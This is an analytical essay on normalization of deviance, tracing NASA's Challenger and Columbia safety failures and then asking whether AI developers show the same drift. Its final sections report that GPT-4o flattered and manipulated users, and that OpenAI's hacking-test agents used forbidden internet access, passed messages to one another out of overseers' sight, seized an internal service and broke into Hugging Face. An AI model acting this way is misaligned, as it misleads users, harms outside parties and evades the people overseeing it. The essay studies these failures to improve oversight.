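The Rogers Commission asked for a safety office that had direct authority throughout NASA and did not depend on the programs it oversaw. In July 1986 the agency created a headquarters office under a senior official. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that this fell short of the Commission's intent because the official had no direct authority over the safety staff at the centers, who still depended on the programs for money. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the arrangement in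 1990 and reported that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". It pointed to central funding as a remedy, which NASA had still not adopted in 2003.

In 1996 NASA handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The contractor took over "oversight" of production and safety, while NASA kept "insight", which meant reviews and metrics in place of many direct inspections. NASA dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspection points. At Marshall, the contract staff supporting the safety office had already fallen from 150 to 80 in 1995, and the office stopped statistical trending of main engine problems. The Rogers Commission had faulted the office for, among other things, not doing trend analysis.

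### An advisory panel that checked the procedures

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had followed NASA longer than any other outside body. Congress created it after a 1967 fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a ground test. Its members reviewed safety studies and operations plans and advised NASA's administrator, who could decline the advice.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel examined the new contract in November 1996 and found that streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. Its *Annual Report for 1997* (1998) was more positive. Members had followed the investigation of the year's most significant anomalies and concluded that everyone involved had shown "scrupulous and tenacious adherence to the standing procedures". They made fewer recommendations than in recent years and took this as a sign that safety was generally good. Their two findings on the External Tank, the part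 that shed the foam, concerned its manufacturing quality and the engine power it could withstand.

The panel checked whether NASA followed its procedures for anomalies, as a compliance audit would. By then managers were treating foam strikes as a familiar repair job, so following the procedures did not bring the strikes to the panel's attention. Roy Bridges, the director of the Kennedy center and one of the managers who signed the certificates of flight readiness, later told investigators that he had looked at every shuttle that came back in his time there. According to Spaceflight Now, he had seen no significant damage from foam and considered it a maintenance concern.

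The panel came close to noticing on one point in 1995, when it questioned whether NASA had properly defined "out-of-family," the label that decided whether an anomaly received a formal review. Four years later, a different team found staff who said they had never liked or really understood the definition. Review of "in-family" problems was voluntary and consisted of looking at a website.

The panel's strongest warning came in its report for 2001, which said that its safety concerns "have never been greater", as Spaceflight Now reported at the time. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had just stepped down as chair, told Congress that he had never been as concerned for shuttle safety. He was worried about money for long-term upgrades to an aging fleet. He said the concern was not for the present flight, according to SpaceRef's *Spacelift Washington*, and the Associated Press' *Lawmakers urged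 to spend funds to keep shuttle safe* (2002) reports him saying that the next flight, and perhaps many after it, would be safe. Columbia broke up less than ten months later, but these warnings were not about foam, which the panel had apparently not seen as a problem.

In July 2002 NASA's inspector general also examined the planned safety upgrades and found them adequately funded for that year. He noted that Congress and the panel had doubts about funding for later years, and made no recommendations, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Details of OIG Safety-Related Work Relevant to Shuttle Program* (2003).

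### The team that found drift in an engine

One group did recognize the normalization of deviance itself. Columbia's July 1999 launch had two serious failures. Five seconds after liftoff, a short circuit knocked out the main controller on one engine and the backup controller on another. A small metal pin also shot out of an engine's injector and ruptured three cooling tubes, causing a fuel leak that made the engines shut down slightly early. Columbia still reached orbit and returned. NASA then appointed a Shuttle Independent Assessment Team under Henry McDonald, the director of its Ames center (not Thiokol's Allan McDonald). The members came from NASA, its contractors and the military, so the team was independent of the shuttle program but not of the agency.

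The pin was there because of a routine repair. When one of the small posts that fed liquid oxygen to the engine wore out, technicians plugged it with a tapered pin about an inch long. They had used 212 pins over the life of the program, and 19 had come out during ground firings without doing damage. All but one of those came out the first time the engine fired after the repair, so a test firing on the ground was a good way to catch a loose pin. But in November 1990 NASA flew an engine without test-firing it after the repair. It did the same with nine more pins on five later missions, and had no trouble until July 1999.

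NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) describes this normalization of deviance without using the term. It says the successful flights "created a false sense of security" and urges the program to "rigorously guard against the tendency to accept risk solely because of prior success". The team thought managers had not seen the history because the repairs were labeled "standard repair", and standard repairs did not come up at the Flight Readiness Review. It calculated that a pin had about a 1 in 10 chance of coming out, but nobody had updated the official estimate as the cases accumulated.

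The team reached these conclusions within a few months, largely by comparing the contractor's account of the pins with NASA's files. NASA's problem-reporting databases contained only three of the ten known incidents, and their criticality ratings ranged from the most serious to the least. A search for a waiver covering the untested pins returned 350 pages of waivers and deviations for that one flight, none about pins. More than 500 waivers applied to the flight, many dating from 1988. Because managers had already approved them, nobody presented them again at the readiness review, and the team believed that this hid the accepted risks from the people deciding whether to launch.

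The team found a similar slide in maintenance. NASA had introduced a "fair wear and tear" allowance that let technicians leave some damage alone based on engineering judgement, without a formal risk assessment. The team thought the allowance might have relaxed standards generally and contributed to the damaged wiring behind the short circuit. Inspectors had since found damaged wires in all four shuttles. The safety office gave the team no direct briefing and had little visibility throughout the team's work. The team wanted NASA to restore the office as an independent overseer, because it had become a mere "safety auditor".

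But time limited the review mainly to the orbiter. The team did not cover the External Tank, though it raised questions about the tank's seals and welds. On the heat shield, which foam from the tank was hitting, it warned against any further cut in inspections but commended past improvements as a successful corrective program. So the people who described the process most clearly did not examine the tank, where it would next prove fatal. They recognized this limit and recommended that other experts examine the tank, the engines and the solid rocket motors. Even then, foam might have escaped notice, because the team had studied the pins by working backwards from a ruptured engine, and foam had not yet caused a comparable failure.

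*Statement of Henry McDonald on appearing before the CAIB, March 6, 2003* (McDonald, 2003) says that NASA acted quickly on many of his team's 120 or so recommendations. It credits the agency with stopping staff cuts at once, adding 100 inspectors at the Kennedy center and planning 800 more. NASA rejected some recommendations as ineffective, and put off or did not carry out others that needed a lot of money or time. McDonald was disappointed that it had not done more. He recalled that his team had asked for a second independent group to check how NASA carried out the recommendations, and for the separate review of the tank, but he reported no follow-up to either request. He received NASA's record of what it had done with each recommendation on March 5, 2003, three years after the report and a month after the accident.

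NASA had also asked the team whether the next shuttle was safe to fly. The team's test was whether the flight would carry less risk than, for example, the July 1999 launch, and after the wiring repairs it appeared that it would. McDonald later stressed that the team had expressed no view on the absolute level of risk. This was honest, but the reviewers had just warned against relying on past flights, and they still used one that had nearly gone wrong as their baseline.

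### Why the safety office stayed silent

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's description of its safety philosophy did not reflect reality. The Board had expected to find a much stronger safety organization than the Rogers Commission found, and NASA encouraged this in its first briefings by saying that any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of a problem. But safety staff were not deeply engaged in the readiness reviews or in the meetings that managed Columbia's last flight. They often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do that analysis.

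The Board's explanation was mostly structural. The safety offices depended on program money, and their staff could not stop a launch. The Board also blamed the 1996 contract. Experienced engineers had changed jobs under it, so NASA relied increasingly on its contractor to find and track problems and had less expertise to question the contractor's conclusions.

A task force studying whether to contract out more of the shuttle program to private companies had identified that last gap in 2002. It reported that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed a "third key", under which an independent safety body would have to approve every launch alongside NASA and the contractor. The Board thought the idea imperfect but agreed that someone independent must be able to stop a flight. It also recommended a technical authority, separate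 from the program, with complete control over requirements and any waivers to them.

### After Columbia

NASA promised to carry out everything the Board had asked for. It set up an Engineering and Safety Center to provide independent tests and reviews (NASA, 2004). It also appointed a Return to Flight Task Group to judge whether it had met the 15 recommendations the Board wanted in place before the next launch. The group had 25 members and was led by two former astronauts.

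In June 2005 the Return to Flight Task Group decided that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15 recommendations. The three it had not fully met were the most directly related to the accident: eliminating dangerous debris from the tank, hardening the orbiter against impacts, and developing dependable ways to repair the heat shield in orbit. The group added that the shortfall did not mean the shuttle was unsafe. Harwood (2005), in *Board: Shuttle safe despite missing 3 recommendations*, reports that members partly attributed the shortfall to how the Board had worded its recommendations, and that the chairman said he would be willing to fly on the next mission. In one respect the Task Group did clearly better than the 1980 committee, because it wrote "Not Met" where the earlier committee had agreed that old tests satisfied the intent of its request. NASA launched Discovery in July.

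Seven members of the Return to Flight Task Group thought the official assessment was too favorable. Writing before the launch, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) said in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that requirements had turned into "goals" when they proved difficult. When it became clear that heat-shield repair would not be ready, the program "simply decreed that it was no longer mandatory". At a review in February 2005, a senior program manager said that items did not have to be certified to fly, and nobody objected, including the more senior people at the table.

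Outsiders had repeatedly criticized NASA for having too many waivers, and the program had become reluctant to add any. So the External Tank project recorded the gaps in the tank's certification in a "Verification Limitations Document". The stated reason was that this would remove the need for waivers. An overseer who judged the program by its number of waivers would have thought it was improving. Another document listed the known risks and marked some as accepted, but it gave no reasons and had no named authors or signatures.

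While NASA was building more than 20 computer models to estimate the danger from debris, an official of the new safety center formally asked for a pause to evaluate them. The program ignored the request, although the center and others later carried out limited reviews.

The seven acknowledged that the improvements to the shuttle were real and that they had the benefit of hindsight. They also thought NASA might have been wrong to accept all the Board's recommendations before working out what they would involve, so some of the later loosening may have resulted from a rash promise. But their criticism of NASA's claims about the redesigned tank was hard to answer. Officials were calling it "safer", the "safest ever" or even "fixed", though nobody had established how risky the old tanks were or measured how much better the new design was.

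Engineers expected the new tank to shed nothing much larger than a marshmallow, weighing about a tenth of a pound, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*, a Space.com report. On Discovery's launch in July 2005, a piece weighing about one pound broke off a ramp they had thought safe, and several other pieces were also too large. The one-pound piece missed the orbiter. NASA did not launch another shuttle until July 2006.

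## How can drift be told from learning before an accident?

Seven members of the Return to Flight Task Group objected when requirements became "goals", and thought NASA's standards were slipping again. A program manager could have described the same change as learning, because by 2005 NASA had found out which recommendations its engineers could meet.

Organizations often relax limits for good reasons. Designers know little about how a new machine will behave, so they begin with cautious limits. Tests and use then show which limits were tighter than necessary. An organization that never loosened any would waste its safety staff's time on harmless deviations. So when an outsider finds that a limit has moved, that does not by itself show that anything is wrong.

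### The hindsight objection

Accident investigators know which part failed, so they can trace its history through the files and find a series of decisions, each accepting a slightly larger deviation than the last. The same files may hold similar series for parts that never failed, but nobody writes those histories. More than 500 waivers applied to a single shuttle launch in 1999, and the shuttle returned safely. A series of small relaxations may be as common in organizations that are learning as in those heading for an accident, and only the accident seems to distinguish them.

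Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argued in *Challenger* that engineers and managers "fine-tune" a system because they have partly conflicting goals and are trying to learn from experience. Fine-tuning lowers the odds of success, and it continues until something serious breaks. On this account, the people who are drifting are also the people who are learning, and they find out which it was when the system fails.

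Even a plainly described change can be hard to classify as drift or learning at the time. In September 2001 William Readdy, a senior NASA official, testified that the shuttle now routinely launched within five-minute windows that "would not have been attempted a decade ago". He presented this as an achievement, and it may have been one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later quoted his testimony to show the assumptions NASA had been working under.

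Research does not settle how to tell drift from learning before an accident, because most of it starts from the accident. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) searched four databases in 2021 and included 33 papers on high-risk industries such as healthcare, oil and rail. It classed 13 as conceptual, meaning that they discuss the idea without collecting data. Most of the others work backwards from accidents, malpractice claims or incident reports, so the papers cannot show how often organizations relax a standard without harm. The review found no agreed theory, and it did not grade the papers' quality because the usual tools do not suit conceptual work.

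The term is also used loosely now. Sedlar and colleagues dropped four studies from their review because it was unclear how they applied the concept, and the remaining studies cover very different conduct. Some describe firefighters skipping safety checks, or chemical plant operators violating procedure to meet production targets. These people broke rules, whereas Vaughan's managers mostly followed theirs and changed what counted as acceptable. A claim that an organization has "normalized deviance" could mean either, and each requires different evidence. The review also treats getting used to risk as partly adaptive, since people in dangerous jobs could hardly work without it.

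A falling number of reported problems is ambiguous in the same way. The review describes a 2013 study that found that reported anomalies declined as shuttle missions accumulated. Successful repairs could have caused the decline, but the researchers thought NASA had probably stopped reporting familiar anomalies. They could not confirm this from the count alone. They would have needed to know whether each anomaly had been fixed or merely accepted.

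An auditor may be able to partly tell drift from learning before an accident by judging the reasons for relaxing a limit. Nobody can know until later whether the change was fatal, but an outsider can check whether someone recorded at the time why the new limit was safe, and can judge that reasoning without knowing how things turned out. Bad reasoning may not lead to an accident for years, and good reasoning sometimes does. An auditor who judges the reasoning will therefore be wrong about some outcomes, but this seems acceptable if the alternative is to say nothing until an accident happens.

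### What survival proves

A common reason for relaxing a limit is that nothing bad has happened so far. A simple calculation shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in a loss, independently of the others. The chance that *n* flights in a row all survive is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a long run of survivals would be very unlikely if *p* were large. Statisticians often use 1 in 20 as the cutoff for what is too unlikely, so they set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. The result, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is the one-sided 95 percent upper bound, the highest chance of loss that the record has not made implausible.

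The table applies the formula to four runs of survivals at NASA. The bipod ramp was a wedge of foam where struts joined the orbiter to its fuel tank, and a piece of that foam destroyed Columbia. Investigators later identified six earlier flights that had lost foam there and returned safely.

| What survived | Number in a row | Upper bound on the chance of loss each time |
|---|---|---|
| Flights that lost bipod foam before Columbia's last | 6 | 39% |
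| Flights with O-ring erosion before Challenger's last | 12 | 22% |
| All flights before Challenger's last | 24 | 12% |
| All flights between the two accidents | 87 | 3.4% |

These figures are the highest risks that the survival record alone could not rule out, and they are far too high for a vehicle with people aboard. Six survivals do make an even chance of destruction unlikely. If each loss of bipod foam had carried that risk, the shuttle would have survived six in a row only once in 64 tries. But six survivals don't rule out a chance of one in five or one in ten. Lowering the upper bound to 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, takes 299 survivals in a row, and NASA had launched the shuttle only 113 times when it lost Columbia.

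The record of other rockets was a better starting point for estimating the risk. *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, written for the National Research Council after Challenger by the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, put the long-run rate of catastrophic failure for solid rocket motors of mature design at 1 in 50. The shuttle used two, so the rate per flight was about 1 in 25. At that rate, NASA had a 38 percent chance of flying 24 times without losing a booster. Its clean record before January 1986 was therefore unsurprising for ordinary solid rockets and gave no grounds for thinking the shuttle's were safer.

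Both assumptions behind the formula also failed, which made the record even less reassuring. The chance of loss was not constant, because NASA changed the putty and raised the leak-check pressure, so later flights differed from the early ones counted in the total. All 24 flights had also launched with the joints at 53°F or above, and even a long run of warm launches is very little evidence about a cold one. The same weakness appears outside spaceflight. Dekker and Pitzer (2015) point out in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* that industries that measure safety by the absence of bad events are still sometimes surprised by large fatal accidents.

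### The flights left off the chart

Counting only whether each flight survived discards most of what engineers knew, because a flight with clean O-rings and a flight with soot behind a burned O-ring both count as successes. Before Challenger, testing for a trend in O-ring damage would have been much more informative, and NASA and Thiokol had all the data they needed to do it.

On the teleconference the night before the launch, participants discussed a chart of the number of damaged O-rings against joint temperature. *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching note by Cherry, includes the chart in its reprint of the opening of a 1989 article by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. The chart covered only field joints and had seven points, one for each flight that had shown damage. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had three damaged rings, but one at 75°F had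 two. The points formed a rough U, and the group concluded that there was no evidence of a temperature effect in the flight history.

They had left out the flights with no damage because they felt that those flights contributed no information. But those flights, all launched at 66°F or above, were needed to work out how often damage occurred at each temperature. The Rogers Commission counted damage on three of twenty flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four at 63°F or colder. (Its twenty appear to include one flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.) A simple calculation shows that if temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 23 inspected flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 1 in 250.

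A fair objection to such a calculation is that someone who already knows the answer can pick the variable and cut-off that fit it. An engineer in 1986 might also have tested the putty, the assembly contractor and the test pressure, and one of several tests will often show a pattern by chance. The temperature test holds up better because Thiokol's engineers had raised cold as a factor in February 1985, on physical grounds, after the 53°F flight. Nine more shuttle flights took place before the Challenger accident. Eight were warm, and one of those had field-joint damage. The only cold one, at 58°F, was also damaged. This single new test in the cold is modest evidence, but it is consistent with what the engineers had proposed.

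The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit fitted a curve to the same flights, using a method called logistic regression that estimates how the chance of an event varies with other quantities. Its formula for the chance *p* that hot gas would erode the primary O-ring in any one field joint was

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 7.8 − 0.17*t* + 0.0024*s*

where *t* is the joint temperature in °F and *s* the leak-check pressure in pounds per square inch. Every 10 degrees of cold multiplied the odds of erosion by about five and a half. The temperature effect was statistically significant and the pressure effect was not, which the committee found curious, since people had blamed high-pressure checks for the holes in the putty. With the pressure at 200, the formula predicts about two eroded primary rings among the six field joints at 53°F, and nearly all six at 31°F.

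For erosion to lead to disaster, gas also had to blow past the primary ring and then get past the secondary ring. Blow-by had occurred at about 29 percent of eroded primary rings, and in two of the seven joints with both erosion and blow-by, the secondary ring had eroded as well. No secondary ring had ever failed, so the committee did not settle on a probability for that step. If the probability was 25 percent, the committee's 90 percent interval for the chance of losing at least one field joint at 31°F was 1 to 12 percent. A Thiokol engineer had written in July 1985 that the secondary ring's success would be a "jump ball". Taken literally as even odds, that gives an interval of 2 to 22 percent. In a separate analysis, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley put the chance of catastrophe at 13 percent or more, compared with at least 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F.

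At the time, Boisjoly said that temperature was a discriminator, but Thiokol's final telefax called the temperature data "not conclusive on predicting primary O-ring blow-by". The telefax had a point in a narrow sense, because the committee found no significant effect of temperature on blow-by once a ring had eroded. But cold made erosion far more likely, and so made blow-by more likely too. The telefax also stated that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat. In a note, Cherry wonders whether the group would have read the chart correctly if the 75°F flight had had one damaged ring instead of two.

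The Rogers Commission was right that a careful analysis would have shown the link between cold and damage, though its claim that damage was almost certain below 65°F rests on four flights. Nobody could have calculated the danger at 31°F with any precision, because that was 22 degrees colder than anything NASA had tried. The committee's interval for the chance of erosion at that temperature ran from 50 to 100 percent. It would have been enough for an auditor to see that the launch would be colder than any before it and that damage had been worse at lower temperatures.

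### Why near misses reassure people

People tend to treat getting through without an accident as strong evidence of safety, though it may be weak evidence. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In their first experiment, participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Both students and NASA staff rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and marked down only the manager whose project failed.

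In the second study, participants ran a simulated Mars rover day by day, with payoffs for the students, and had estimates of possible wheel damage. Everyone received the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by separating felt risk from calculated risk, because people can know the figures and still feel safer.

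Some of that response could be reasonable. If participants doubted the failure data, earlier survivals told them a little about the true failure rate, just as surviving six foam losses does. But survival reveals little about a probability that is already known, and both groups received the same figures. The experiments were also short, and participants risked small payoffs rather than lives, so the results show that the tendency exists but not how strong it was at Marshall.

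Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people take bigger risks after near misses when they interpret them as disasters that did not occur. According to AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, the researchers call a near miss "resilient" when the account stresses that the protections worked, and "vulnerable" when it stresses luck. Resilient accounts substantially reduce people's precautions. Vulnerable accounts leave precautions about where they would be if people had heard nothing, which suggests that reporting close calls may not by itself make an organization careful.

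NASA and Thiokol described the O-ring history as evidence of resilience. Managers kept trusting the secondary ring because, on some flights, it had sealed as intended after the primary failed. An engineer could have said, just as accurately, that on those flights one of two barriers had failed and the other had already begun to burn.

People who grow comfortable with a risk can be right to do so. One study reviewed by Sedlar and colleagues drew on interviews with 28 participants in aviation. Experienced pilots said they had grown used to flying in bad weather, and they took more risks than novices. They may have become complacent or become better pilots, and asking them how safe they feel would not show which, since they would feel safe either way.

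### Four questions for a relaxed limit

The arithmetic, the missing flights and the near-miss experiments each suggest a question an outsider could ask on the day someone relaxes a limit.

1. Is there new evidence besides survival? A run of good outcomes excludes only very high risks, and people overrate it.
2. Did someone set the limit before seeing the result? A limit drawn just above the latest damage will always contain the latest damage.
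3. Do the people relaxing it understand the cause? Without that, they cannot know whether the next case resembles the earlier ones.
4. Could any result have stopped the activity? If no finding would have led to a halt, the review was not testing anything.

NASA's decision in March 1984 to accept some O-ring erosion on flight 41-C is a good test case because it was more careful than its reputation suggests.

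NASA had reasonably good new evidence. Its charts cited a test and a calculation rather than the safe return of earlier flights. But the test showed only that a thinned O-ring would hold, not that the gas would stop eroding it at the predicted 0.090 inch. Later hot-gas tests provided real evidence for raising the tolerable depth to 0.125 inch. An auditor who asked only whether there was new evidence would have approved both steps.

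The second answer is mixed. NASA wrote down the 0.090 figure before 41-C flew, and the flight stayed within it. But the figure replaced a design limit of zero, and engineers produced it only after two flights had shown field-joint erosion. Commission member Robert Hotz suggested to Mulloy that his criteria for flight had gone up as experience of erosion went up. Mulloy agreed that this was true for the case in which a primary ring had never sealed.

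NASA fails the third question, and people could have seen this at the time. The charts listed blow holes in the putty as only the "most probable cause". At an earlier review for the same flight, Thiokol had asked whether the secondary ring would survive if the primary let a jet of hot gas through. The Rogers Commission later found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had fully understood how the joint sealed.

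The fourth question could not be answered with confidence in 1984, because the charts did not name a result that would ground the fleet. By July 1985 the answer was clear. The charts had also given 0.090 inch as the maximum erosion for nozzle joints, but flight 51-B had 0.171 inch. That was also past the 0.15 inch at which a ring fails to seal, according to experiments cited by the National Research Council's committee. NASA flew again in July. Six months before the accident, an auditor who compared the limit, the result and the next launch date would have seen that exceeding the limit did not stop NASA from launching.

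NASA's return to flight after Challenger is a useful contrast. NASA had imposed the strictest possible limit by grounding the fleet. In June 1986 the Rogers Commission set conditions for resuming flights. Engineers were to understand, test and verify every booster joint, with trials that matched the launch configuration as closely as possible and covered the full range of temperatures. NASA took 32 months from the accident to redesign and requalify the booster, and flew again in September 1988. It knew the cause of the failure, the conditions were set more than two years before the flight, and the evidence came from tests whose results could have kept the fleet on the ground. Safe flights alone could hardly have provided such strong evidence. After 87 more of them, the upper bound on the failure rate was still 3.4 percent, barely below the 1 in 25 expected of ordinary boosters.

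The comparison makes the questions look somewhat better than they are, because stopping was easy after an accident had just killed seven people, and NASA was approving a new joint rather than accepting a fault in an old one. Nobody seems to have tried questions like these on a large set of relaxations that turned out well, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. It may be high for the third question, since engineers safely use many things they do not fully understand. A single bad answer is probably best treated as a reason to look further. A poorly understood cause combined with no stopping point is much more serious, and the O-rings had both problems by the middle of 1985.

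### Safety evidence or competition?

Another proposal is to look at what happened before each relaxation. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) accept most of the hindsight objection. They concede that the full record of drift exists only after a failure, and that the signs they see at AI companies also fit organizations learning under difficult conditions. But they offer a "partial discriminator", which is that relaxations should follow new safety information if a company is learning and competitive events if it is normalizing deviance.

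Researchers could test whether AI developers are normalizing deviance or learning by collecting successive versions of their safety policies and model reports, coding the direction of each revision, and comparing the dates with safety incidents and competitive events. If companies are normalizing, procedural language should become more permissive and clauses that allow adjustment to competitors should become entrenched. If they are learning, capability thresholds should become qualified or stricter. The documents are public, and researchers could analyze them before anything goes wrong, which is an advantage over the accident literature.

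The proposal would probably have given the wrong answer for Challenger. NASA changed its O-ring standard right after receiving safety information. Managers first called erosion acceptable a month after flight 41-B came back with damage, and Mulloy declared the 51-B problem closed a week after Thiokol opened the joint. A researcher coding those dates would have marked both decisions as learning. Production pressure from the flight schedule and budget was constant, so the timeline had no spike to match against the decisions. The failure was in how people used the safety information, which can't be seen from the dates.

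The direction of a policy change is weak evidence of drift. Learning can properly loosen a threshold as well as tighten it, so an auditor who counts every loosening as drift assumes what the audit is supposed to find out. Timing is also weak evidence when competitors release models often. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70 percent chance that a rival released a model in the month before any given date. Six policy revisions would then all follow a rival's release about 12 percent of the time by coincidence, and few developers have revised their policies often enough for an auditor to rule out coincidence with much more confidence. A company can also drift without revising its policy if its staff interpret it more loosely each year. NASA had come to accept some O-ring erosion by the time Challenger launched, although the design still allowed none.

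The method is more useful for choosing which revisions to examine. Auditors should apply the four questions to a relaxation that cites no safety evidence and appears days after a competitor's launch before they apply them to one that comes with test results. Sometimes they don't need to consider timing, because the policy itself lists competitors' conduct as grounds for relaxing a safeguard.

Inspectors could take out an O-ring and measure the burn, but Barkett and colleagues point out that with an AI system it is often unclear whether a strange result is an anomaly at all. This difficulty affects the questions as much as the dates. Developers will seldom be able to say they understand the cause. An auditor would then have to rely more on whether the company set its limit in advance and whether it can name a result that would have stopped the release.

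## Are there signs of it at AI developers?

Barkett and colleagues believe that AI developers already work under the conditions that led NASA to accept burned O-rings. Besides Challenger, they studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They found four mechanisms behind these accidents and argue that all four affect AI developers at once.

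### The argument from four mechanisms

Production pressure at AI developers comes from competition among a handful of companies and from rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues say this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, so that people who want to wait must win an argument against people who want to release. Robert Lund of Thiokol testified to the same reversal at a meeting he attended the night before Challenger flew. For AI companies, Barkett and colleagues instead cite four general works on technological races, three of them from 2018 or earlier. These works are good evidence that companies have an incentive to release quickly, but they are not evidence of what any company decided.

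A company gets false assurance from past success when a model passes its tests, goes into use and causes no disaster. The company takes this as proof that both the model and the tests are good, and starts from that belief when it judges the next model. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, has used Vaughan's term for a similar habit among the companies that sell and use AI products. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* quotes Rehberger's complaint that these companies stop supervising a model's actions because "it worked last time".

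Structural secrecy follows from how the companies divide their work. Safety researchers, product teams and executives have different incentives and see different information, so a tester can record a worrying result but have no power over the release. Some safety researchers have said this publicly when they left.

The last mechanism Barkett and colleagues describe is the erosion of independent oversight. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. The paper compares this to the 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator. "Erosion" fits Boeing better than AI, because outside oversight of AI developers, which the paper calls embryonic, was never strong enough to erode.

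Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence also fits companies that are learning. They also concede that AI companies know far more about this danger than NASA did. The companies employ large safety teams, and some prominently publicize the risks. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness is not enough if the organization stays the same, but they admit that this is "easier to assert than to verify empirically".

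The four mechanisms make drift more likely, but only particular decisions can show that it happened. NASA was under the same pressures when it halted flights over a cracked fuel duct as when it kept flying with damaged O-rings. For each decision, an outsider can ask whether there was an earlier warning sign, how staff classified it, who decided to continue and what changed afterwards. The fullest public accounts of such decisions come from OpenAI, partly because it has published so much about its own failures.

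### The update that felt slightly off

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained its decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. But no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that work part of its release process.

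Before a launch, experienced staff also talk to the new model informally, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said the update felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The formal tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it despite the testers' concerns, mainly because the users had responded well, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

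The user trial was poor evidence on this point because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI suspected that one cause of the problem was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If so, the company had trained the model partly on user approval and then used user approval to check the result.

OpenAI did not measure sycophancy before the launch, so no such result could have stopped it. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to delay launches. The testers were in much the same position as Roger Boisjoly, who could not quantify his worry about cold O-rings.

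This is weak evidence of normalization of deviance, though. The public account describes one decision, and normalization takes several, each easier than the last. OpenAI also reversed itself quickly. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and its user trials looked good. This was the right lesson. Someone inside the company could easily check whether it has kept the promise, but outsiders mostly cannot, because they seldom hear about blocked launches.

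In November 2025, lawyers for teenagers and adults who say ChatGPT harmed them filed seven lawsuits in California. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If they mean the original release in May 2024 and can prove their claim, the decision in April 2025 would have been at least the second time that OpenAI overrode the same kind of warning.

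### The warnings before Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models were running as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report on August 26. Together they give the dates when staff noticed something wrong. The "message board" in the table is OpenAI's name for the place where agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages.

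| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the board's existence |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
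| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and restricted access; testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | They began stopping the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.

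By June 27, two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, first the team in May and then the responders who investigated the alert. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know on July 5 and 6 that it existed. The information stayed with the people who had found it, as the O-ring figures stayed with Marshall's quality staff.

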